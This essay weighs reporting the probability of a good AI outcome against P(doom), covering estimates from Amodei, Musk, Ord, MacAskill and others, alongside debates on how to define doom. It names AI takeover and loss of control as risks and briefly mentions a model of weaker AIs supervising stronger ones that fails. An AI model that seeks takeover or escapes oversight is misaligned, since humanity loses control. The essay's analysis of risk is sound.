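# Reporting the probability of a good AI outcome instead of the probability of doom

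## Doom figures and good-outcome figures

People who discuss the long-run risks of advanced AI often sum up their view with P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A rival proposal is to lead with the probability of a good outcome. In September 2025, at the Axios AI summit in Washington, Jim VandeHei, who runs the news site, asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his P(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term. He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%.

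The two figures add up to 100%, so, read literally, Amodei left no room for a middling future, such as one where AI makes many people richer but leaves most of the world's troubles as they are. *Amodei on AI*, Axios' own report of the exchange, quotes nothing from him about such a future. But he was answering on stage and may not have had it in mind.

Most of the coverage focused on the 25%. Axios put it in the headline and quoted only that figure in a post on X. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* mentions the 75% in the line under the title, then compares the risk to a car with a one-in-four chance of exploding each time it is started. Windows Central reported the 75% as the chance that AI will not doom us, a much weaker claim than Amodei's. A year later, when P(doom) became front-page news, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*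 (2026) repeated his 25% and left out the 75%.

The emphasis on doom figures comes partly from the questions interviewers ask. VandeHei had asked for a doom number, and an editor who prints the answer is not hiding anything. In July 2023, a Fortune journalist asked Amodei a more neutral question, whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI, and he gave the good outcome first. He guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, thought the answer would comfort or terrify readers depending on whether they see a glass as half full or half empty, but the article's title still emphasized the frightening part.

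### Others who give both numbers

On the "All-In" podcast in September 2024, Elon Musk gave AI an 80% chance of bringing prosperity and a 20% chance of bringing annihilation. His numbers, like Amodei's, add up to 100%. Business Insider included both in its headline, *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) covered Musk's remarks at an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, but the title, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, included only the probability of a bad outcome.

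In *My AI Opinions*, a list published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander puts his P(doom) at 20%. By doom he means that the first AIs that humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, for instance by serving a regime with abhorrent values. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so his figure for existential catastrophe in this wider sense would be about 44%.

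Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to us. The difference between the two figures is the chance of futures in which very effective entertainment keeps people happy while important parts of human life are missing. Someone who knew only his P(doom) and subtracted it from 100% would get 80%, which is twice his chance of the first kind of utopia and four times his chance of the second.

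### What P(doom) measures

P(doom) is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects doom. The odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI. Someone with a P(doom) of 20% would regard odds of four to one against doom as fair. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, the figure does not mean that doom has happened in a fifth of past cases. It is also not the chance that catastrophe is already inevitable, though the word "doom" may suggest that.

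Some people who give these figures treat them as rough. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". Scribner (2026) reports both the figure and the remark in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Alexander thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% if nobody pauses AI development and a few points below if somebody might. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed at 18%, and concedes that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

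The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning well, many of whom worried about AI early. In 2010 Tyler used the term again to suggest that an organisation that raises money to avert doom is a poor source for estimates of how likely doom is. The term was still insiders' shorthand in late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published dialogue. It became common in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, began to warn the public. That year the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic".

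Doom figures reached the wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios suggested that the uproar arose because people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear it from Boeing's head of safety just before take-off.

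What counts as doom varies by speaker. Hubinger meant extinction, with a deadline. Scribner notes that others include the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists more of the events that can hide behind the term:

- AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years;
- AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years;
- everyone dies shortly after artificial general intelligence arrives (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), on the assumption that it does arrive;
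- the same, but after superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

One person's estimate can vary widely depending on the event chosen. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put human extinction and an AI takeover at about 20% each, with some overlap between the two. Any of the three figures could have been reported as his P(doom). Hinton gave two figures in 2024 for a different reason. His independent impression was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10% to 20% after taking everything into account, including other people's views.

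Doom figures cause misunderstandings because people define "doom" differently. Suppose someone thinks that AI will very probably take control away from humanity but leave people alive. If they use "doom" to mean extinction, they can honestly put its probability at 5%, and a listener who counts a takeover as doom will think they expect things to go fine.

Published estimates of the probability of doom range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun in 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety). The table in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Amodei at 10% to 25%, Musk at 10% to 30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%.

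### Flourishing, security and the middle

The headline figure is the single number a person or survey uses to sum up a view of AI's long-run outcome. It could be the probability of flourishing or of existential security instead of the probability of doom. Flourishing is a future that is very good by some stated standard, which requires more than survival. Existential security is a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low.

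Much of the current interest in flourishing comes from *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the philosopher William MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill writes that people who try to improve the far future mostly work on making sure that humanity survives, and that perhaps they should work on making the future wonderful instead. In the opening essay of the series, he estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects a surviving world to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. So a person can have a fairly low P(doom) and still expect the future to be much worse than it could be.

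That 10% is not a probability. MacAskill (2026), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, approximates the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities:

expected value ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given that humanity survives. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the product is 0.08, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. F is an average, so very different beliefs can produce the same figure. An F of about 0.1 could come from a one-in-ten chance of the best future with something barely worth having otherwise, or from certainty of a future a tenth as good as the best, with no chance of anything wonderful. Turning F into a chance of flourishing requires deciding how good a future must be to count as flourishing, and writers on the subject draw that line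 in different places.

In a review on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes an image from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which the road to a glorious future crosses a narrow rock ledge above an abyss and humanity is now on the ledge. Existential security means having crossed it. Survival to some date is not enough, because people could be alive in 2100 and still be on the ledge. A world that has reached existential security may not be flourishing, since it could be safe but drab or unjust.

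A medical example shows how these figures relate to a doom figure. Suppose that of every 100 people who have a certain knee operation, 60 end up free of pain, 30 notice no change and 10 come out worse. A surgeon can tell a patient that 10 in 100 come out worse, which is a loss frame (wording that states what people lose), or that 90 in 100 do not, which is a gain frame (wording that states what people win or keep). Both statements describe the same fact. The probability of an event's complement, meaning that the event does not happen, is always one minus the probability of the event, so the probability of not coming out worse is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

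She could also say that 60 in 100 end up free of pain. This too is a gain frame, but it is a different fact, and the patient cannot work it out from the 10 because another 30 notice no change. In the debate about AI, those 30 correspond to middle outcomes, which are neither doom nor good, such as stagnation, a mediocre order that lasts, or an oppressive one that people survive.

Replacing "a 10% chance of doom" with "a 60% chance of flourishing" changes the event being described as well as the wording, whereas replacing it with "a 90% chance of no doom" changes only the wording. Amodei made a claim about flourishing, but Windows Central reported it as a claim about avoiding doom.

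### Where the positions part

Some people want speakers to put the chance of flourishing or of existential security first, because that is what they hope to bring about. Others would keep the probability of doom because it is a blunt number that quickly exposes a disagreement. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of asking someone who builds AI at a leading company for their estimate. It treats an answer below 1% as a sign that the person probably does not know the arguments, and an answer of 80% as a cue to discuss what someone in that job should do. A third group would publish neither figure. Some of them object to the number itself, which Shendruk calls "a hunch with a percent sign". Others, such as the economist and columnist Tim Harford in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), doubt that swapping such estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation.

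Reporting the probability of a good outcome requires some agreement on what counts as good. It also matters how much probability people put on outcomes between good and doom. If they put none there, as Amodei's and Musk's numbers imply, the good figure and the doom figure give the same information and differ only in wording. Surveys that ask about good and bad outcomes together can help measure how much probability people put in between. Experiments could test whether audiences that hear the good figure believe or do anything different from audiences that hear the doom figure.

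## The case for reporting the chance of a good outcome

Few people have argued outright that a good-outcome figure should replace P(doom). The writers who come closest mostly wanted people to think harder about how good the future could be, and most of them give no probability of a good outcome. Their arguments together still make a reasonable case for reporting one, though some steps are missing.

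### Having an aim and measuring it

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) sought a better definition of existential catastrophe and found that their definition also had an opposite. They begin with extinction, the simplest definition, which is easy to understand but too narrow. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, crushes every rebellion for thousands of years, and ends only when a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The regime did most of the damage when it took over, long before the eruption.

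Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it more widely, to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. His definition covers the regime above, but not a regime that leaves people a slight chance of escape. If they did escape, the loss would not have been permanent, so the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe, even though people had strong reason to prevent it.

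Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this problem by using expected value, the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and an existential eucatastrophe as an event that leaves much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

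For example, suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and humanity's prospects have an expected value of 50. A regime then takes over, leaving a 1 in 20 chance of regaining those prospects and a worthless future otherwise. Expected value drops to 2.5, which is a catastrophe. If people then overthrow the regime, expected value rises from 2.5 back to 50, which is a eucatastrophe. If escape becomes impossible instead, expected value falls to 0, which is a second catastrophe.

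The authors think that Earth has probably had at least one eucatastrophe already, the origin of life. They conclude that people should seek such events as well as avoid catastrophes, and point out that some already do, by trying to make the world prepared for whatever comes instead of averting one threat at a time. In a January 2015 forum post, *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, Cotton-Barratt suggested raising existential hope through governance with a longer view and a shift in society's values.

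"Existential hope" would be a poor alternative to P(doom) because it is the chance of a big improvement in humanity's prospects, and people who think those prospects are already excellent see little room for one. If someone expects the future to be 90% as good as it could possibly be, no event can raise that by more than a ninth, while someone who expects 5% can hope for a twentyfold rise. So the greatest optimists would have to report almost no existential hope. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not put a number on existential hope. The philosopher Hilary Greaves also treats the eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of the catastrophe, and in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* considers how useful the notion would be in practice.

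Ord's later work offers a better target for a headline figure. He thinks humanity's first task is to reach existential security. It could then take its time working out which futures are best before trying to bring one about. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes that some people avoid giving figures because they do not want to be pinned down, but that he would "love to be pinned down" because others could then find his mistakes. He was defending his estimates of risk, but the same reasoning applies to estimates of success.

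Reporting the chance of a good outcome can also show effects that a doom figure misses. Suppose a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 2% but also cut the chance of flourishing from 60% to 30%, because people would go without the medicine and wealth that AI might have brought. Anyone who means extinction by "doom" and follows only that figure would call the ban a clear success.

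The chance of a good outcome can also mislead when reported alone. A reckless project might raise the chance of flourishing from 60% to 65% and the chance of extinction from 10% to 30%, by making the outcomes in between much less likely. Anyone who looked only at the chance of flourishing would approve of the project. So the argument from aims is a good reason to report the chance of flourishing, but a weaker reason to report it alone.

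### Ord's estimate of one in two

Ord has published a probability for a good outcome. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and fulfils its potential at about one in two (listed in a public database of existential risk estimates; Aird, 2020). He takes fulfilment to mean "something close to the best future open to us", which is a very high standard.

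In the same book he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, which leaves about an 83% chance that humanity gets through the century. He puts the chance of the good outcome at only 50%, which implies that humanity has about a 60% chance of fulfilling its potential if it gets through (0.50 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.60). The other 40% covers catastrophes after 2120 and futures that avoid catastrophe but still fall short.

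The one-in-two estimate has no deadline and covers every kind of risk, including pandemics and nuclear war, so it is not a forecast about AI. It is also rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, also by Aird, quotes Ord's warning that each risk in his table could easily be three times higher or lower. Aird thinks even this is surprisingly precise for such a subject. The warning can't apply to the one-in-two estimate itself, since three times 50% is 150%.

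Ord separately puts the risk that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in ten. He explains this estimate in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He sees about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he sees an 80% chance that humanity survives the transition and stays in charge of its future. That leaves a 20% chance of failure, and half of 20% is 10%.

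Ord states the conditional part of his AI estimate as an 80% chance of success. But that is the chance that people keep control, and they could do so and still manage the future badly. The figure is closer to a probability of doom restated in positive terms than to a probability of flourishing.

The interviewers' introduction mentions that the future could be better than almost anyone believes, but the only probability it gives for humanity's future as a whole is the one in six. Ord does not seem gloomy. In another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he said that how good the future could be is "what really motivates me". Even so, the number people associate with his book is the chance of disaster.

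Aird's database shows how rare good-outcome figures were in 2020. Of its twelve entries under total risk, only Ord's one in two is specifically the chance of a good future. A few of the others were originally stated as chances of survival. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie called humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". The database lists this as a risk of extinction of at least 30%. The conversion is fair, but a reader who saw only the percentages would not guess that Leslie had meant to be encouraging.

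### Why survival is not enough

In the Forethought essays, MacAskill compares the potential gains from raising S, the chance of survival, and F, the expected value of the future if we survive. He starts with an S of 80% and an F of 10% of the value of the best feasible future, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best feasible one.

If people removed all the risk, S would rise to 1 and expected value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. If they left the risk alone but made every surviving future as good as possible, F would rise to 1 and expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first. In general:

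gain from perfect survival = F × (1 − S) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

gain from perfect flourishing = S × (1 − F) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The multiple depends heavily on S and F. It is 361 when S is 95% and F is 5%, and nearly 10,000 when S is 99% and F is 1%. It falls below one when S is smaller than F. If someone has a P(doom) of 95% and agrees with MacAskill that F is 10%, then raising S to 100% would add 9.5 points, while raising F to 100% would add only 4.5. So the argument should persuade people who think humanity will probably survive, but it gives the most pessimistic people no reason to stop talking about doom.

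The figure of 36 also comes from comparing two complete solutions, and nobody can deliver either. On MacAskill's numbers, raising F by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising S by one point, and raising F from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as removing the risk to survival altogether. He does not know how hard it would be to raise F, which he considers the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that work on flourishing is comparable in priority to work on survival.

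To explain why a surviving world would do so badly, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays, compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, if the ship steers well towards it, or if the crew can send out smaller boats and only some of them need to arrive. They argue that the island is small, because a future can go wrong in many ways that its inhabitants would hardly notice, and that people in the future are unlikely to steer straight for it. A world like ours, but without its worst problems and with plenty of what people now want, might still be far worse than the best people could achieve.

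MacAskill adds that if humanity only just escapes extinction, its future is likely to be worse than average, because the narrow escape is some evidence that it was badly coordinated or vulnerable. Saving such a world may therefore do less good than saving an average one. He also thinks most people already care a great deal about avoiding disaster in their own lifetimes, and much less about whether the distant future is as good as it could be.

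If he is right, P(doom) leaves out most of what is at stake. His 10%, being an average and not a probability, cannot take its place as a headline figure, but it does limit how likely a very good future could be. Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. If F is 10%, at most a fifth of surviving futures, weighted by probability, can be mostly great, because a larger fraction would push the average above 10% on its own. Multiplying by the 80% chance of survival gives an overall chance of at most 16%. It could also be zero, if every surviving future were worth exactly a tenth of the best. (This assumes that no future is worse than nothing. If some are, the limit is higher.)

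MacAskill's illustrative numbers imply a 20% P(doom) and a 0% to 16% chance of a mostly great future. Someone with these numbers would sound gloomier if they led with the good figure. People who hope a positive headline would make the debate more optimistic may be thinking of numbers like Amodei's 75%, which depend on a much easier standard for "good" or much more confidence that people will meet it.

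### Motivation

Talking about good outcomes also gives people a goal to work towards. In the essay *Positive Visions for AI*, the bloggers Rudolf and Florence complain that visions of the future have become less ambitious as AI has come closer. The founders of the AI safety movement talked about colonising the universe. Many of their successors believe that extinction is close and concentrate on preventing it, while those who work on policy avoid talking about grand futures so as not to look weird.

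Their own hopes range from AI that files people's taxes and handles their parcel returns to tutors for everyone, cures for diseases and AI negotiators that help rival countries find a compromise before anyone goes to war. They want a culture to have a story about where it is going. They also say that the plausible risks extend to extinction.

Rudolf and Florence also worry that talk of catastrophe could help to cause it. They cite the myth of Oedipus, whose father heard a prophecy that his son would kill him and ordered the boy's death. Oedipus survived but grew up elsewhere, so he didn't recognize his father when he killed him. They also cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who they say became interested in AI through Yudkowsky, one of its most pessimistic critics. They add that AI models learn how AIs behave partly from what people write about them, so writing about murderous machines might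 have some influence on real ones.

These examples are suggestive at best. Altman is one person, and Yudkowsky's warnings also drew people into safety work. The father's mistake was trying to kill a child, and a more cheerful prophecy might have led him into a different one. It is also unclear how much of the worry applies to a number. Even if every forecaster switched to reporting the chance of flourishing, AI models would still be trained on stories about evil machines.

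Loss aversion seems to favor reporting the probability of doom. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. If that holds for the future of humanity, a 20% chance of losing everything should motivate people more than an 80% chance of keeping it. One reply is that the original experiments used hypothetical gambles with known odds and fairly small, personal stakes. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, and it would affect everyone, possibly decades from now, on a scale that is hard to imagine.

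This reply is fair, but it only removes a reason to prefer the doom figure and does not show that hopeful messages work better. Supporters of positive visions also point to health research in which messages about the benefits of exercise or quitting smoking worked better than messages about the harms of an unhealthy life. But if studies of gambles for small sums are too unlike the case of human extinction to settle the matter, these health studies are too.

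The essay also contains a comparison that counts against reporting any single headline figure. Rudolf and Florence imagine a nuclear power station operator who tries to keep the reactor in the narrow range where it neither dies out nor explodes, rather than asking whether uranium is good or bad. An operator who could see only the probability of an explosion, or only the probability of a good year's electricity, would not know which way to turn the controls.

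### Proposals for an actual figure

None of these writers asks people to publish the chance of a good outcome in place of P(doom). Cotton-Barratt and Ord define a concept but give it no number, Forethought gives an expected value rather than a probability, and Rudolf and Florence give no figure. Ord comes closest with his one-in-two estimate, but he did not offer it as a replacement for his one-in-six estimate. Amodei, Musk and Alexander gave good-outcome figures alongside their doom figures but did not argue that the good-outcome figures should come first. Names such as P(bloom), P(utopia) and P(success) would be easy to understand, but none has caught on as P(doom) has.

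Another problem is that the arguments support different figures. If the aim is to track progress on humanity's first great task, the figure should be the probability of existential security. If the aim is to address MacAskill's worry about mediocre futures, it should be the probability of something far better than security. If the aim is to motivate people, even "a 90% chance of no doom" might be enough, as long as it makes them want to help, but that is only the probability of doom restated in positive terms.

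MacAskill's idea of viatopia might suit a headline figure better than flourishing. Viatopia is a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He prefers this aim because he thinks people know so little about what the best futures would be like that committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. Viatopia would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making big decisions. People who disagree about utopia could perhaps agree on whether the world had reached viatopia, which would make its probability easier to discuss. MacAskill does not estimate that probability in the essays.

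## The case for keeping the doom figure and the case for dropping both

Most defenders of P(doom) agree that it is crude, but they like it because one short question shows whether two people see the same danger. Liron Shapira, who asks guests on his podcast Doom Debates for the number, accepts that the answer may carry only about one bit of information. He mainly wants to know whether the figure falls between 10% and 90%. He says more than a third of his guests do not accept that range. Some give a figure like 0.1%, and others question whether such a probability makes sense.

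The estimate of one bit is about right. If a third of guests fall outside the range and two-thirds inside it, learning which group a guest belongs to provides 0.92 bits of information. But the edges of the range are arbitrary. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave Shapira a figure of 8% to 12%, which is partly inside the range and partly outside it.

### Tegmark and Ball

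Shapira's favourite example is a debate on whether to ban superintelligence, Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ball is a policy analyst who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan. After more than an hour of debate, Shapira asked both for their P(doom). Ball said about 0.01% and Tegmark said over 90%. Shapira concluded that their policy views were "totally downstream" of these numbers. He thought they would start to propose similar policies if they agreed on 25% or 40%.

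Ball's and Tegmark's numbers reflect a huge disagreement, but they describe different events. Ball's covers AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark's covers humans losing control of superintelligence, whether or not anyone dies, if companies may legally launch it first and worry about lawsuits later. Tegmark said afterwards that his 90% assumed no regulation, and that he was "quite optimistic" because he did not expect China to allow a race to build something nobody can control.

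Ball feared a different outcome, in which a few people who control the means of violence rule over a large underclass. He called this very likely and thought that licensing AI would make it even more likely. If Shapira had counted lasting tyranny as doom, Ball's figure would presumably have been much higher, and he would have opposed licensing just as firmly. So at least part of his policy view does not depend on a low P(doom).

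Asking for the probability of a good outcome would probably have been a worse way to reveal this disagreement. If Tegmark counts a loss of control as bad, his probability of a good future without regulation could not have been above 10%. Ball's might also have been low, because he fears tyranny. Shapira would then have heard two pessimistic answers and could have missed that Tegmark feared the machines while Ball feared the people who would license them.

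*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues, more modestly, that the number lets you ask "why?". It concedes that two people who already know the arguments should skip the number and discuss how the world might survive, and that the term isn't worth spreading to people who haven't heard it. But asking how likely AI is to kill everyone still seems useful with anyone. A researcher who calls the risk "high" could mean 2% or 80%, and many who mean 80% are cheerful and don't bring it up.

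### Failure rates

Engineers describe dangerous systems by how often they fail. Aviation authorities in the US and Europe ask designers to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The equivalent success rate, 99.9999999% per hour, is harder to read because people have to count the nines. An airline that loses ten aircraft in every thousand flights could also report that 99% of its flights land safely, which may sound reliable. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* says he tells ordinary people that his P(doom) is above 1% and that no passenger plane with those odds of crashing would take off.

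Extinction also differs from most failures because nobody can learn from it. Max Harms, who works on aligning AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If an aeroplane crashes, its designers go back to the drawing board, but if a superintelligent machine kills everyone, there are no designers left. A good outcome that fails to arrive this century might still arrive in the next one. That is a good reason to give the irreversible loss a number of its own, even for people who care most about flourishing. (The line is not perfectly clean, because a mediocre world order that never ends would be irreversible too.)

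A high probability of a good outcome can hide a large risk. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who calls himself a rosy optimist, puts his P(doom) at 2.6% but still considers the situation dire. If he told the public only that he saw a 97.4% chance of avoiding doom, he would be accurate, but few people would guess that he was worried. If doom means that everyone dies, a 2.6% chance of it is an expected loss of more than 200 million lives.

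One weakness of the comparison with engineering is that P(doom) has no accident record behind it. Tegmark has tried to base a figure on a model instead. He and three graduate students modelled a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones step by step, and found that it failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Other people can check and dispute the assumptions behind that number, which they can't do when someone simply makes up a P(doom).

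Tegmark also wants companies, before they launch a system, to make a quantitative case that it will not overthrow the US government, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. Ball doubts that regulators would do this well. He thinks the American drug regulator still relies on old assumptions, such as that a disease takes the same form in everyone who has it. But even if Tegmark is right, the comparison with drugs does not support reporting a doom figure alone, because regulators also ask how many patients a drug helps, and they will approve a dangerous one if it cures enough people of something worse.

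### Unreliable numbers

People who would publish neither figure object that nobody knows the number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that evidence of this kind of risk may come too late to act on, but points out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions. The objection is fair as a point about precision but less convincing as a case against estimating at all, because a government that prepares for pandemics and ignores aliens has made a rough judgement of how likely each is, even if no official writes it down.

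Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his P(doom) because he was not confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. He would presumably decline to give a probability of utopia for the same reasons.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which he labels complete speculation, is mostly about persuasion. King has argued with many opponents who dismiss the figure as made up, and some of them end up rejecting probability theory. He thinks that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that if they hear a strange number attached to a strange claim, they may permanently reject both. Campaigners warned the world about nuclear war and climate change without building their public case on personal probabilities, so he suggests that people say "it's risky" and practise with harmless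 numbers first, such as a 60% chance of going to a party.

King also thinks the term has become a badge. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and their opponents can dismiss all "doomers" as soon as one of them makes a bad argument. A reader replied that the belief that AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger badge than the term. King answered that people often react to phrases more than to ideas, and that someone who hates "eugenics" may listen to a case for embryo selection.

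There is some evidence for keeping the doom figure in how concern about AI spread. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's post recalls that many people dismissed arguments about tiny risks to a vast future as a kind of mathematical blackmail, and he thinks they began to listen when they heard that the risk was not tiny. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has told Harms that the term is catchy enough to make people think about a subject they would otherwise ignore. Harms agrees but thinks other things could do the same.

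A good-outcome figure would share the first of King's problems, since "a 40% chance of flourishing" is just as strange to someone who dislikes explicit probabilities. It might avoid the second for a while, because no group is identified with it yet. But the people most likely to adopt it are enthusiastic about AI, including some who sell it. When the head of an AI company gives a 25% chance of disaster, he is saying something awkward for his business, but a 75% chance of a wonderful future sounds more like an advertisement, even if he is equally sincere about both.

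### Ambiguity

The doom figure's worst problem is probably that people mean different things by "doom", and even defining it as strictly as extinction does not solve this. Harms has met people who give a P(doom) of about zero because they think AI would keep some thousands of people alive for science, or to trade with aliens, even though it might kill 99.999% of humanity.

A wide definition of doom also causes problems. Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, complains that people treat a future as free of doom as long as humanity survives. If AI left us the Solar System and kept the rest of the 4 billion galaxies within reach, we would lose nearly all of our potential, which counts as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. But many people would find it odd to use the same word for that future and one in which machines kill everyone for their atoms. Everyone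 born in the first future might live a very good life. Whether it is a disaster depends on how much it matters that trillions of other people never exist. Someone who thinks this matters little may care much more about preventing a lasting tyranny.

The remedy is to split the figure. Someone could give separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment, which are different events with different causes. They could also say how much of value would be left if humans died out, since we might be replaced by conscious machines with a rich culture or not replaced at all. One commenter who dislikes P(doom) sees nothing wrong with asking for the probability of an AI takeover, and thinks it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving one.

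A good-outcome figure would be even more ambiguous than a doom figure, because no good outcome that anyone has proposed as a headline measure is as easy to recognise as extinction. People can disagree about whether a takeover that leaves everyone comfortable counts as doom, but they will agree on whether everyone is dead.

### Missing conditions

Yudkowsky has a very high P(doom) himself, but he wishes people would stop trading the number. He had spent two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and felt that as soon as they began to listen, they took up P(doom) instead. His first objection is that the number leaves out what anyone does about the risk. He also thinks that it works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", and that most people who give one have no training in calibrated forecasting.

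A P(doom) averages over the choices that humanity might make:

P(doom) = P(rush) × P(doom if we rush) + P(no rush) × P(doom if we do not)

Suppose Ann puts the chance of a headlong rush to superintelligence at 50%, with a 90% chance of doom if it happens and 10% if it does not. Her P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ben also thinks a rush is 50% likely, but he puts doom at 50% either way, so his P(doom) is the same as Ann's. Ann has a strong reason to want AI slowed down and Ben has none, but their P(doom) figures don't reflect that difference.

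A milder version of this happened in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, an episode of Shapira's podcast. Harms put the chance of doom at 80% to 95% if companies keep charging ahead. Shapira said his own figure was only 50%, probably because he had already factored in the chance that humanity pauses, so the two may hardly disagree.

The good-outcome figure has the same flaw. A 40% chance of flourishing could come from 10% after a rush and 70% without one, or from 40% in both cases. Reporting two conditional figures would fix this for either number, though it has drawbacks. The Yudkowsky post suggests separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could be much too high as a forecast, but people would quote it as one.

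### Fatalism

Harms also objects that a probability is the wrong tool for someone who can affect the result. A football player should be trying to win the match, not betting on it like a spectator. In his example, he tells his wife he sees an 8% chance of their divorcing within five years. She might take this as a sign that he does not believe in the marriage and answer with 14%. That would worry him in turn, and the forecasts could help to end the marriage. Similarly, a national leader who says that rival countries will never slow down on AI suggests to them that his own country won't either.

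A low P(doom) can also mislead. Harms has met people with a low P(doom) who think rushing ahead would be extremely dangerous but trust humanity not to do it. Anyone who hears only their number will conclude that there is little to be careful about. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of King's post similarly complained that P(doom) breeds "fatalistic futility" because it looks like a constant of nature, when human decisions could change it a lot.

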